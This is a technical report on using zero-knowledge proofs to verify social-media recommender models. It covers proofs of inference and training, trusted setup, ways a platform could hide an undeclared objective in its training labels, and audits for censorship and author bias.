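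Chen and colleagues published full measurements a year later for Twitter's MaskNet ranker and Facebook's DLRM recommender design. They used a rented Amazon server with 32 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory.

| | MaskNet | DLRM |
|---|---|---|
| Learned numbers | 48.1 million | 764,300 |
| Arithmetic operations per run | 96.2 million | 1.9 million |
| Time to prove | 358.7 s | 34.4 s |
| Time to check | 22 ms | 12 ms |
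| Size of proof | 6,816 bytes | 18,816 bytes |

MaskNet's operation count is about two per learned number, enough to score one post for one viewer. An ordinary processor does that much arithmetic in a small fraction of a second, so proving took thousands of times longer than running the model. The DLRM figure may not represent large recommenders, which usually store most of their learned numbers in tables with an entry for each user or item. A model with 764,300 numbers has little room for such tables.

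Much of ZKML's contribution was a program that chooses the gadgets and the grid's shape. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one version of each operation, proving DLRM took 859.5 seconds instead of 34.4. The number of rows must be a power of two, so one extra row can nearly double the time. ZKML also requires inputs of a fixed length, so a platform would have to pad or cut each viewer's history to the same size.

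The method hides the weights but reveals the network's design. X has published its design anyway, but a company that considers its design a trade secret might object.

A more serious limit is that the proof covers the circuit, which is a rewritten copy of the model. Chen and colleagues call the match between a circuit and the original computation a major concern for all such systems, and they did not prove it for theirs. If an engineer left one range check out of the maximum gadget, a prover could pass off 151 as the larger of 151 and 298, and every proof would still be valid. Even a correct circuit uses rounded numbers, while the production model normally doesn't. Rounding changed the accuracy of three image classifiers by at most 0.01 percentage points. The paper has no such test for the two recommenders, and a change too small to alter a classifier's answer could still swap two posts with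 nearly equal scores.

### What has made proving faster

Many newer systems use the sum-check protocol, which proves that a long sum has the total the prover claims. For example, adding up h(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ over the four ways of setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 or 1 gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

1. The prover adds up over x₂ only and sends q₁(z) = 7z + 1. The verifier checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
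2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and calculates q₁(5) = 36. The prover sends q₂(z) = h(5, z) = 16z + 10, and the verifier checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and calculates q₂(7) = 122. It then needs a single value of h to finish, and h(5, 7) is indeed 122.

A sum of a million terms needs only twenty such rounds. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, applies this to a whole network, as Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) explain in *zkComposer*. Each number in a layer is a sum of terms from earlier layers, so the prover can reduce a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it. The prover works backwards in this way until the only claim left is about the input and the weights, which it has already committed to. Unlike in a halo2 grid, it doesn't have to commit to most of the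 numbers in between.

Chen and colleagues compared two proof systems on VGG-16, an image classifier. zkCNN, which uses sum-check, took 88.3 seconds to make a proof, while ZKML took 584.1. But zkCNN's proof was larger, at 341 kB compared with 12.1 kB, and zkCNN works only for the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

Lookups have improved too. In ZKML, a table can't have more rows than the grid, so using more precise numbers may require a larger circuit. *ZKTorch* uses a lookup method whose proving time doesn't depend on the size of the table, which would help with the rare predictions that a coarse scale rounds away. *NanoZK* (2026) still uses an older kind of lookup. When the width of a network block rose twelvefold, from 64 to 768, its proving time rose only from 4.8 to 6.3 seconds, because the table accounted for most of the work.

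*ZKTorch* also proves each operation with a protocol designed for it, then folds the many small proofs into a few by adding them together with random multipliers. On the same machine, it was six times as fast as ZKML on the language model GPT-2. Chen, Tang and Kang proved one step of a speech-recognition network with 120 million learned numbers in 19.4 seconds, on a server with 64 threads and 4 TB of memory. That network is more than twice the size of MaskNet, so a current system might prove a MaskNet score much faster than ZKML did. But size is a poor guide to proving time. A network for medical scans with only 19 million learned numbers took six and a half days to prove, because it applies the same numbers repeatedly across a large three-dimensional image.

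Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up the two heaviest calculations in KZG-based provers. One adds up many curve points to make commitments, and the other converts polynomials between their values and their coefficients. Programmers have made the point additions so fast on GPUs that the conversions can now take up to 90% of the time. Other GPU provers process proofs in batches, with every part of the chip working on a different proof. Batching would suit a feed, which has many posts to score with the same circuit.

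Sanjaya and colleagues found that one sum-check prover stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads because the processors were waiting for data from memory. Their system splits the network into groups of layers and makes a separate proof for each. The prover commits once to the numbers that pass from one group to the next and uses the same commitment in both proofs, so it can't change them in between. Proving the groups in parallel cut proving time by a factor of up to 3.25 for image classifiers and 4.83 for GPT-2. Also splitting GPT-2's input text into parts raised the factor to as much as 6.84. When the prover proved the parts one after another instead, peak memory fell by a factor of up to 8.1. A feed gains less from the parallelism, since X's model scores each post separately and different servers can already prove different posts. The memory saving could matter more, because it would let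 a platform use cheaper machines.

A prover can save far more time by giving up some secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate numbers of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a small sample for the verifier to check. Each proof is about 3.4 MB and includes some of the model's weights, so a platform that answered many requests for proofs would gradually reveal its model. The verifier can also miss a small change because it checks only a small sample.

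### Few results on recommenders

Most of these advances come from work on image classifiers and language models. The *ZKTorch* tests include no recommender, though the system has a ready-made way to prove that a list is sorted. The 2024 ZKML measurements remain the closest published match to a social-media ranker, but X has since replaced MaskNet with a transformer.

One recommender has at least reached a public website. Giza's *Moving Beyond Black Box Recommendations* (2025) describes a trial with Rekt News, a site that investigates cryptocurrency thefts. The program suggests articles that use similar distinctive words. It turns each article into a list of numbers, one per word or short phrase, with the highest numbers for terms frequent in that article but rare elsewhere. It then compares two articles by the angle between their lists. The reader's browser checks a proof of about 32 kB,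 and a badge beside each recommendation shows the result.

This is useful evidence that checking can be simple enough for ordinary readers, but not evidence about a hidden ranking model, since the algorithm is public and has no learned weights. The algorithm also ignores what the reader has done before, though Giza planned to add data on user behaviour later.

Commercial use of proofs for large AI models is also rare. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of inference. It classed the method as still needing research and development.

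### What soundness depends on

A KZG proof is sound only if nobody knows the secret number τ. The false claim f(3) = 11 shows why. To pass the check, a cheat needs the hidden value of

(τ² − 10)/(τ − 3) = τ + 3 − 1/(τ − 3).

The published powers of τ are enough to compute the hidden value of τ + 3, but not of 1/(τ − 3). KZG's security depends on the assumption that computing such fractions is infeasible. Anyone who knew τ could compute them and prove any claim, even a false one.

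Somebody has to create the powers of τ, so KZG needs a trusted setup. Many people take part, and each mixes in a random number and then deletes it. The result is secure if at least one of them was honest. Chen and colleagues used a setup with more than 75 participants, which works for any model whose circuit has up to 2²⁸ rows. New participants can still add to it, so a regulator who did so before a platform started making proofs would not have to trust the others.

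ZKML can also use an inner-product argument (IPA), a type of commitment that needs no trusted setup. It relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, finding how many times a point on a curve was added to itself, given only the starting point and the result. For MaskNet, proving took 364.9 seconds, about as long as with KZG, but checking the proof took 2.28 seconds instead of 22 milliseconds.

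Hash-based proofs use hash functions instead of elliptic curves. The prover commits to a long list of numbers by hashing them in pairs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. It then reveals a few randomly chosen entries, with the hashes that link them to the final hash. STARKs, the family that Giza used, work this way. They need no trusted setup, but their proofs are usually larger than elliptic-curve proofs.

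| Commitment | Trusted setup | Main assumption | Expected to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | Yes | Certain problems on pairing-friendly elliptic curves are hard | No |
| Inner-product argument | No | Discrete logarithms are hard | No |
| Hash-based | No | The hash function is secure | Yes |

A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. It could then recover τ from the published powers and forge KZG proofs for every model that uses that setup. It would also break inner-product arguments. An older proof would remain good evidence if reliable records showed that it was made before such a machine existed, because nobody could have forged it then. The sum-check protocol doesn't rely on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, so a system built on it can resist quantum computers if its commitments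 are hash-based.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", so quantum computers are no longer the only concern. They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect KZG or inner-product arguments. Elliptic curves protect much of the internet's traffic, but KZG needs special curves that support pairings, and a weakness in one kind of curve may not affect another. The companies said that the findings leave the US government's post-quantum standards intact. One of those standards is a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions, which is mildly reassuring for hash-based proofs.

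## Proving that a model was trained on the declared objective

A proof of training shows how a model's weights were produced, whereas a proof of inference takes them as given. It comes closest to proving what a system optimizes because the statement being proved includes the loss function. In a feed like X's, the loss covers only the predicted reactions, not the action weights, so the platform would also have to prove the scoring claim.

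### One step of training

Training repeats a short calculation many times. The program makes a prediction, compares it with what happened and adjusts each weight slightly. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes, determines the direction and size of the adjustment.

Suppose a model with one weight w predicts a like with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where x is a number describing the post. If w = 0 and x = 1, then p = 0.5. If the viewer liked the post, the label y is 1, and the gradient of the loss −ln p is (p − y)x = −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With the squared error (p − y)² as the loss, the gradient would be −0.25 and the new weight 0.0025. A circuit for the first loss accepts 0.005 and rejects 0.0025, so a platform cannot declare one loss and apply another to the same committed data.

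Training a deep network requires a gradient for each weight. The program computes these gradients in a backward pass, which starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers. Much of this computation resembles ordinary inference, so a circuit can reuse many of the same gadgets. For example, the backward pass of a convolution is another convolution.

### ZkAudit's training protocol

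Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built the training half of ZkAudit on steps of this kind:

1. The provider publishes a separate commitment to each training example and sorts the commitments alphabetically.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training will use the examples.
3. The provider trains the model from random weights or from a public pre-trained model. For each batch of examples, it proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the change to the weights. If some layers stay fixed, it proves only their forward pass.
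4. The provider publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The random order prevents a trainer from arranging the examples so that the model behaves differently on particular inputs in a way that nobody can detect afterwards. If no public source of randomness is available, the provider can hash all the commitments together and derive the order from the result. This is weaker because the provider could keep changing the random number inside one commitment until it got an order whose outcome it liked, although judging each order might take a whole training run.

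### Why low precision spoils training

Training needs finer arithmetic than inference because each adjustment to a weight is small. At a scale factor of 512, an adjustment of 0.0005 is about a quarter of a unit, which rounds to zero. A thousand such adjustments should move a weight by 0.5 but would leave it unchanged. At a scale factor of 8,192, each adjustment is about four units, and training can proceed.

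The direction of rounding matters too. The simple division gadget drops the remainder, so 1,000 ÷ 512 gives 1 although the true answer is 1.95. These errors all point the same way and build up over a long calculation. To round a ÷ c to the nearest whole number b, ZkAudit uses the equation

2a + c = 2c · b + r, with r between 0 and 2c − 1.

For 1,000 ÷ 512, this becomes 2,512 = 1,024 × 2 + 464, so b is 2. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues went back to rounding down, three image classifiers lost 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy. They didn't run that comparison on a recommender.

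Each doubling of the scale factor roughly doubles the time to prove a step.

### The film recommender

The recommender in the ZkAudit experiments predicts how a person will rate a film. Its training set held 900,188 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, taken from MovieLens, a public collection. The model keeps a list of 100 numbers for each user and each film, joins the two lists, and passes them through two layers to get a predicted rating. The model has about a million learned numbers in total. The declared objective was to minimize the mean squared error of the predicted ratings.

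Proving the training step for one rating took 3.2 seconds at the lowest precision and 23.8 seconds at the highest. At a scale factor of 8,192, the model's error matched that of ordinary training, and each step took 10.5 seconds to prove. Checking a proof took about 6 milliseconds.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the full training but only estimated the time and money needed to prove it. Proving takes 10.5 seconds per rating, so proving one pass through the data would take their rented server about 109 days and cost about $3,400. The provider could finish sooner by using many servers, because once training is done it has the weights from before and after every step and can prove the steps in any order. If each rating had its own proof, the verifier would receive about 4 GB of proofs and need an hour and a half to check them.

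This convincingly showed in 2024 that a recommender's loss function could be part of a proof. But a social network's ranker is trained on far more than 900,000 events, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference.

### From single steps to whole runs

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, which uses recursion so that a verifier doesn't have to check a separate proof for every training step. The proof for step 100 establishes that the prover holds a valid proof for the first 99 steps and that step 100 was computed correctly from the resulting weights. The latest proof therefore covers the whole run. It is 1.36 MB and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training lasted.

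Each proof is slow to produce. Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million learned numbers, and took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure of 882 seconds and compares it with other systems' times. The table adds the recommender and zkDL, a system by Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023).

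| System | Model | Learned numbers | What the prover proved | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | A whole training run | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments |
| ZkAudit | Film recommender | About 1 million | A step on one rating | 10.5 s |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | A step on one image | 328 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | One step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments |
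| zkDL | Eight-layer network | 10 million | A step on 64 examples | Under 1 s |

The zkDL and Kaizen figures aren't directly comparable, even though zkDL's looks far better. The networks differ, and Kaizen's proof of a step also covers all the steps before it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that neither system implemented softmax, so neither could handle a transformer like X's ranker.

Other researchers have designed proofs for particular kinds of model. *ZKBoost* covers decision trees, and *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) covers recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. *Training Witnesses* (2026) objects that such methods don't carry over from one training algorithm to another, and calls exact certification "practically intractable at scale when done naively".

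A platform that adapts an existing large model has an easier task. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove LoRA's forward pass, backward pass and update, and test the method on language models with up to 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls such fine-tuning the natural place to start, and notes that a prover can fold the proofs of the steps into one certificate. The certificate would cover only the adaptation, so it would not show whether the original model already favoured some authors.

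In most of these systems, a platform also can't train as usual and add the proof later. Graphics processors train with floating-point numbers, which round differently from the whole numbers in a circuit, and the differences build up over thousands of steps. The platform has to train with the circuit's arithmetic from the start, as ZkAudit does. Two recent projects try to remove this restriction:

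- DeStefano, Golub and colleagues (2026), in *Spain*, let each equation hold approximately, within a set error. They put the usual cost of proving at 100,000 to a million times that of the computation itself and aim for at most 1,000 times. Hiding the data is not one of their goals, so a platform with secret weights could not use the system as it stands.
- Peigné and colleagues (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proving the very floating-point operations that the chips performed. Theirs is a design for the largest training runs.

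### The procedure can be correct and the model poor

A proof of training shows that a procedure was followed correctly, but the procedure itself may be useless. If it sets the learning rate to zero, every step is correct and every proof is valid, but the final weights are the random numbers that training started with. The verifier therefore has to see the learning rate, the number of steps and the starting point, and judge whether the procedure could produce a good model.

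A platform could also make ten honest training runs from different random starting weights and publish the proof for the one whose rankings it liked best. All ten would use the declared loss function, but the platform would choose among them by some other criterion. To prevent this, the platform would have to register each run before starting it and take the starting weights from public randomness too.

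### Proving the result instead of the run

Another approach is to prove that the weights are good, however the platform found them. For example, a prover can show that a list is sorted without proving which sorting program it ran. *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs* (Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to optimization.

This example simplifies one of theirs. The task is to choose a and b, neither of them negative, so that 3a + 4b is as large as possible, subject to two limits:

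a + 2b ≤ 14 and a − b ≤ 2.

The prover offers a = 6 and b = 4, which gives 34. To prove that this is the maximum, it also supplies the multipliers 7/3 and 2/3. The verifier multiplies the first limit by 7/3 and the second by 2/3, then adds them. The left side comes to 3a + 4b and the right side to 34, so no permitted choice can give more than 34. If the prover had offered a = 5 and b = 4, the total would have been 31, and the verifier could have used the same multipliers to show that this was at most 3 below the maximum. The difference between the bound and the value achieved is called the duality gap.

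Angel and colleagues use the duality gap for linear programs like this one and for semidefinite programs, a related class in which the unknown is a matrix. Both are convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl, so any point where it is flat is the bottom. Training a linear model to minimize its total absolute error is a linear program, so a platform with such a ranker could prove how close its loss is to the minimum. In tests on standard problems, proving these certificates took 30 to 40 times as long as finding the solutions, a small overhead for this field.

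For models trained by gradient descent, Angel and colleagues replace the duality gap with a check that the gradient is zero for every training example. With 100,000 examples, this takes one pass through the data instead of the roughly 50 that training needs. They tested it on linear classifiers, with data that a classifier can separate without error. Records of likes rarely meet that condition, because two viewers with identical histories may react differently to the same post, and then no weights can make both gradients zero.

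With a deep network, the check can pass when the weights are bad. Take a network with one hidden neuron, whose output is v · max(0, wx), and two training examples:

| Input x | Correct output | Output if w = −1, v = 1 | Output if w = 1, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With w = −1, the neuron gives zero for both inputs, and the total squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. Slightly changing w or v would leave the output at zero, because w would still be negative and v would still multiply zero. Every gradient is therefore zero and the certificate is valid, although w = 1 would fit the data perfectly. The loss of a deep network can have many such flat places at different heights. The duality gap doesn't solve this problem either, because the bound can lie below the true minimum when the problem isn't convex, and the gap would then be above zero even for the best weights.

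### Proving the loss on an auditor's data

A prover can still measure the loss of a large network without showing that it is the lowest possible. Despite its title, *zkLLMPoT* takes this approach. The auditor first chooses a loss function and a range of acceptable values. The trainer then fixes the circuit and commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test text only after this commitment, so the trainer can't tune the model to it. Finally, the trainer proves the model's loss on that text.

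Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof on 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion learned weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the separate operations on made-up numbers and added up the times, so nobody has yet produced a complete proof at that speed. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the trainer can reuse the commitment in later audits. These times don't depend on the number of training steps.

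The protocol can also compare the model with an earlier version to show that training improved it on the declared objective. Liang and colleagues cite published work in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A difference that large is easy to verify. But in the same work, the loss on the original kind of text rose from 1.19 to 1.63, so the result depends heavily on which test the auditor chooses.

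This is the behaviour claim applied to the training objective, so it can't rule out an undeclared objective either.

### An undeclared objective can hide in the data

The platform controls the training data and can use it to pursue an objective that is not in the declared loss. Deleting likes on a rival's posts is a crude example, but a short calculation shows that the method is general.

In the model with one weight, call the raw output z = wx. The gradient of the declared loss with respect to z is p − y. Now suppose the platform wants to lift posts by authors it favours, and secretly subtracts λz from the loss for those posts, where λ is a small number. This rewards the model for a higher output, and the gradient becomes

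p − y − λ = p − (y + λ).

The right-hand side is the gradient of the declared loss with λ added to the label. The platform can therefore keep the declared loss, alter the labels, and get exactly the same weights as it would from the secret objective, along with a valid proof of training.

Even if a circuit required every label to be 0 or 1, the platform could still record as likes one in thirty of the views in which someone saw a favoured author's post but did not like it. If the true like rate is 10%, the model learns to predict 0.10 + 0.90/30 = 0.13. For post A from the earlier example, this raises the score from 0.0151 to 0.0363, above post B's 0.0298.

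The platform doesn't need false records. If, for favoured posts, it drops a quarter of the views that ended without a like, the predicted chance of a like rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.75 × 0.90), or about 0.129, and A still overtakes B. Engineers often drop some views without likes to keep a training set manageable, so this wouldn't look odd. Counting each like on favoured posts as 1.33 examples has the same effect.

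A platform has even more freedom in choosing labels when its declared objective is vague. If it promises to maximize "satisfying" viewing, it could label a video as satisfying when the user watches for ten seconds, watches for two minutes, or rates it well in a survey. Each choice would lead to a different feed under the same loss function.

A test of the model's overall loss would probably miss the change to A. If one test view in a thousand is of a favoured author's post, predicting 0.13 instead of 0.10 for those views raises the average loss by about 0.000004, which is too small to notice when the average loss for an event with a 10% chance is about 0.325. A test on 10,000 views of the favoured authors' posts alone would expose the change, with 1,300 predicted likes against about 1,000 real ones, but the auditor would have to know which authors to test.

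A better remedy is to prove more of the data preparation. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that a complete audit of a service like Twitter would also need proofs that the input data are valid and that the platform processed them correctly. The platform could commit to its raw log of views and reactions, publish its rules for labelling, weighting and dropping records, and prove that the training set follows from both. A rule that treated some authors differently would then be public. The audit would still depend on the log being authentic. Even an authentic log reflects earlier rankings, since users can't react to posts that the feed never showed them.

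### Proofs for a model that keeps changing

Platforms retrain their rankers continually as new posts and reactions come in, so a proof for January's weights is no evidence about February's. Kaizen suits this because the number of training steps need not be fixed in advance. The platform could extend the same proof with each day's data. But at 22 minutes for a VGG-11 training step on 16 examples, a single prover could handle only about 1,050 examples a day. A recommender needs less work per example, and at ZkAudit's speed on a film recommender, one server could prove about 8,200 examples a day.

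A platform that waited for a proof before deploying each new model would have to serve an outdated one in the meantime. It could instead publish the commitment when the new model goes live and supply the proof days or weeks later. This would protect users only after the model had been in use, but the platform would know that it risked exposure if it departed from the declared procedure.

The *zkLLMPoT* protocol is better suited to frequent retraining, because the computation needed to measure a new version's loss doesn't depend on how many training steps produced it. The auditor would need fresh test data for each version, since the platform could train the next model on the data from the last test.

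## Proving the result of an audit without opening the model

A proof of training cannot rule out a preference planted in the data, but an auditor can still examine how the finished model behaves. The auditor writes an audit function F, such as "score these 600 posts and count how many score lower than this one", and sends it to the platform. The platform runs F on its hidden weights, and on its training data if F needs them, then publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check later. Because the proof refers to the committed weights, the platform can't run the audit on a specially prepared model.

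The auditing part of ZkAudit works this way, starting from the commitments that its training protocol produces. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues considered two other ways to keep a model secret during an audit. One is a trusted third party, which both sides would have to accept and which would need access to the platform's trade secrets. The other is multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute on data that stays hidden from each of them. By a rough estimate, training an eight-layer network that way, with protection against cheating, could take 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees.

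The platform still has to agree to the audit function F. A function that returns the training data is valid, but no platform would run it. Requests that are harmless individually can also reveal too much together, since a long series of proved scores would help a competitor copy the model.

### ZkAudit's censorship audit

When a user suspects that a platform is suppressing a post, ZkAudit's censorship audit can estimate the post's quantile, the share of other posts that the model scores lower. If the model ranks the post above 90% of the others but hardly anyone sees it, something other than the model's score is limiting its reach.

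The platform doesn't have to prove every score, because a random sample gives a good estimate. Each sampled post either scores lower than the disputed one or does not, so the audit resembles estimating the bias of a coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share in a sample of n posts misses the true quantile by more than e is at most 2 · exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure chance d gives

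n = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For an error of 5% and a failure chance of 10%, n is 2.996 / 0.005, which rounds up to 600. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the audit on their film recommender at two levels of precision:

| Allowed error | Samples | Cost | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | $0.42 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 14,979 | $10.59 | 0.1% |

If 540 of the 600 sampled films scored lower, the auditor could be at least 90% confident that the true quantile was between 0.85 and 0.95. The actual errors were much smaller than allowed because Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound.

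The sample size doesn't depend on how many items there are, so sampling is most useful for a large collection, such as everything posted in a day. It can be wasteful for a small one. The recommender's data covered only 3,706 films. Proving every film's score for one user would cost about $2.60 at the same price per score and give an exact result.

These figures are for a model with about a million parameters. Chen and colleagues took 358.7 seconds to prove each score from Twitter's older ranker, so 600 samples would take one server two and a half days.

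The counterfactual audit is far more expensive. It measures how the recommendations would change if the inputs or settings had been different. For example, an auditor could ask whether an author would rank as high if the training data left out likes from accounts later banned as fake. The platform has to train the model twice, prove both runs and compare the results. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost at $8,456 for the film recommender, or 0.07% of the $13 million they give as the average cost of an S&P 500 company's financial audit. This comparison understates the cost for such a company, because its recommender would learn from far more than 900,000 ratings.

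### Publishing a proved test score

An audit can also produce a certificate that goes with a model when others use it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe how a provider can make a proof of inference for each case in a chosen test set and package the proofs as a certificate of the model's performance. Their software reads a standard file format, so it can handle many kinds of model.

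A user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the certified model produced it. The provider only has to save the input and output when it answers, and can make the proof later. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove".

If the provider publishes all the proofs with their outputs, anyone can calculate the model's overall accuracy and check other properties. For example, a facial-recognition system could be much more accurate for white men than for other people, which the separate outputs would show but the overall accuracy would not. But a competitor could use those outputs to train a copy of the model. The provider can instead publish only the overall accuracy and one more proof, which shows that every inference was valid and that the overall accuracy was calculated correctly. This protects the model better, but readers can no longer look for problems that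 the auditor didn't think of.

South and colleagues measured the time and storage that one proof required for several small models. Each proof for a small image classifier took 3.1 seconds, so proving results for a test set of 10,000 images one at a time would take about nine hours. For a language model with only 250,000 learned numbers, proofs took 46 minutes per token and the proving key filled 219 GB. Newer provers are much faster, as the *ZKTorch* results show, but South and colleagues' caution that a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself" still applies.

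### Preferences hidden in the weights

The censorship audit uses the model's score as its standard, so it does not detect bias when the model itself undervalues an author. A proof of the scoring claim does not detect this bias either, because the published rule uses whatever the network predicts.

X's code shows how a preference can move from a visible rule into a model. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 release those multipliers were gone or no longer ran. Instead, the code passed the author's verification status to the ranking model, which could use it to raise scores, lower them or do neither. In the newer retrieval system, a network also combines a representation of each post with one of its author before the search begins, according to codepointer's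 *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*.

Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, says in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code openly favored Elon Musk's posts, and Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the January 2026 code, he says, such biases are built into the model. He argues that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts learns to promote populist and right-wing posts because anger and insults get quick reactions. Musk would then no longer need to tell programmers to write a political slant into the code. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, since Wiedemann had no access to the production weights.

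The process that Wiedemann describes can occur even when a platform follows its declared objective. Suppose viewers like one author's posts 13% of the time and similar posts by others 10% of the time. A model that predicts 0.13 and 0.10 is accurate, and a platform that ranks by those predictions is doing what it declared, whether or not the result is good for public debate. If the true rate is 10% for both, the same predictions amount to an undeclared preference for that author. An auditor can tell these cases apart by comparing the predictions with real reactions.

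### Changing only the author

A matched test looks for an author preference directly. The auditor takes a viewer u and a post i, has the model score the post as if author j had written it, then changes only the author to k and has the model score it again. The model passes if

|s(u, i, j) − s(u, i, k)| ≤ m,

where m is the largest difference the auditor will accept. The circuit runs the model twice, subtracts one score from the other and checks that the difference lies in the allowed range. The platform can prove how many of 10,000 pairs passed without revealing any of the scores.

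In the earlier example, a platform tampered with its training data to raise a favoured author's predicted chance of a like from 0.10 to 0.13. Post A would score 0.0363 under that author's name and 0.0151 under another's. With m set to 0.01, the pair would fail. The pair would also fail if viewers really preferred the author, so auditors should compare the predictions with real reactions before accusing the platform of cheating.

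In a course project at MIT, Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues extended existing fairness proofs to cover counterfactual fairness, which requires a model's decision to stay the same when only a protected attribute changes. Bekavac and Mayer list a test of this kind among the things researchers should request from X, with two inputs that differ only in verification status.

A model can pass a matched test and still favour an author:

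- The accepted difference may be too large. The original scores of posts A and B are 0.0147 apart, so with m set to 0.02 a hidden bonus of 0.015 would pass and still reverse their order.
- The model may recognize an author by other signs. If it has learned to favour a politician's slogans or links to a particular newspaper, changing the name on the post leaves that preference in place.
- The auditor may have to leave out familiar authors. A viewer is more likely to reply to a friend than to a stranger, so a fair comparison uses two authors with whom the viewer has no history. Any preference among the accounts that the viewer follows then goes untested.

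Like any test of the ranking model, a matched test misses preferences in retrieval and in cases the auditor left out. Some pairs are also unrealistic. If the auditor puts a president's name on a teenager's joke, the model was trained on nothing like it, so its prediction may be a poor guide to how it treats real posts by either person.

*FairZK* (2025) needs no test cases because it proves a limit on unfairness from the model's weights. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, about the size of Twitter's older ranker. In a linear model, if the score includes a term 0.02 × v, where v is 1 for verified authors and 0 for others, then verification adds exactly 0.02 to any post's score, and a proof about that one weight covers all posts. In a deep network, the effect of v depends on the other inputs. A simple way to limit it is to multiply the largest factors by which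 each layer can magnify a change. If each of ten layers can at most double it, the limit is 1,024 times the original change, even if no real post comes close. Limits calculated this way can be too loose to distinguish a fair model from an unfair one, so matched tests are still useful.

Audits can also be done without proofs. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* proposes giving researchers limited access to the models that estimate how relevant an item is to a person. For one measure of fairness, protecting users' privacy multiplied the number of samples needed by at most about 6.3. That increase is modest, but the researchers would have to trust that the platform's answers came from the model it uses in practice. A proof of inference would remove part of the need for that trust.

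### Test data drawn after the commitment

All these tests depend on where the test data come from. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) already distinguished test data known only to the tester from data the model's maker has seen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can be certified above 99% accuracy on known audit data and score below 30% on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography is sound in such a case, but it proves a result only about the audit data.

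The remedy is to make the test data independent of the model. As in *zkLLMPoT*, the platform first commits to its weights. The auditor then draws n test cases at random from the population of interest, and the platform proves how the committed model performs on them. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found that most either didn't state when the auditor reveals the data or assumed the provider was honest about its model or training data.

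With this order, the auditor can use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the model's error rate on the whole population from its error rate on the sample. Suppose the platform claims an error rate of at most t, and the auditor passes any model whose error rate on the sample is at most t + e. With n samples, the chance that the sample error rate differs from the true rate by more than e is at most 2 · exp(−2ne²). If n is large enough, a model with a true error rate of t or less will almost certainly pass, and one with a true error rate above t + 2e will almost certainly fail. Luck and colleagues calculate that 10,000 samples with e = 0.02, or 40,000 with e = 0.01, keep the chance of either mistake below one in a thousand. If a platform claims 99% accuracy and passes, the auditor can rely on a true accuracy of at least 95% with 10,000 samples, or 97% with 40,000.

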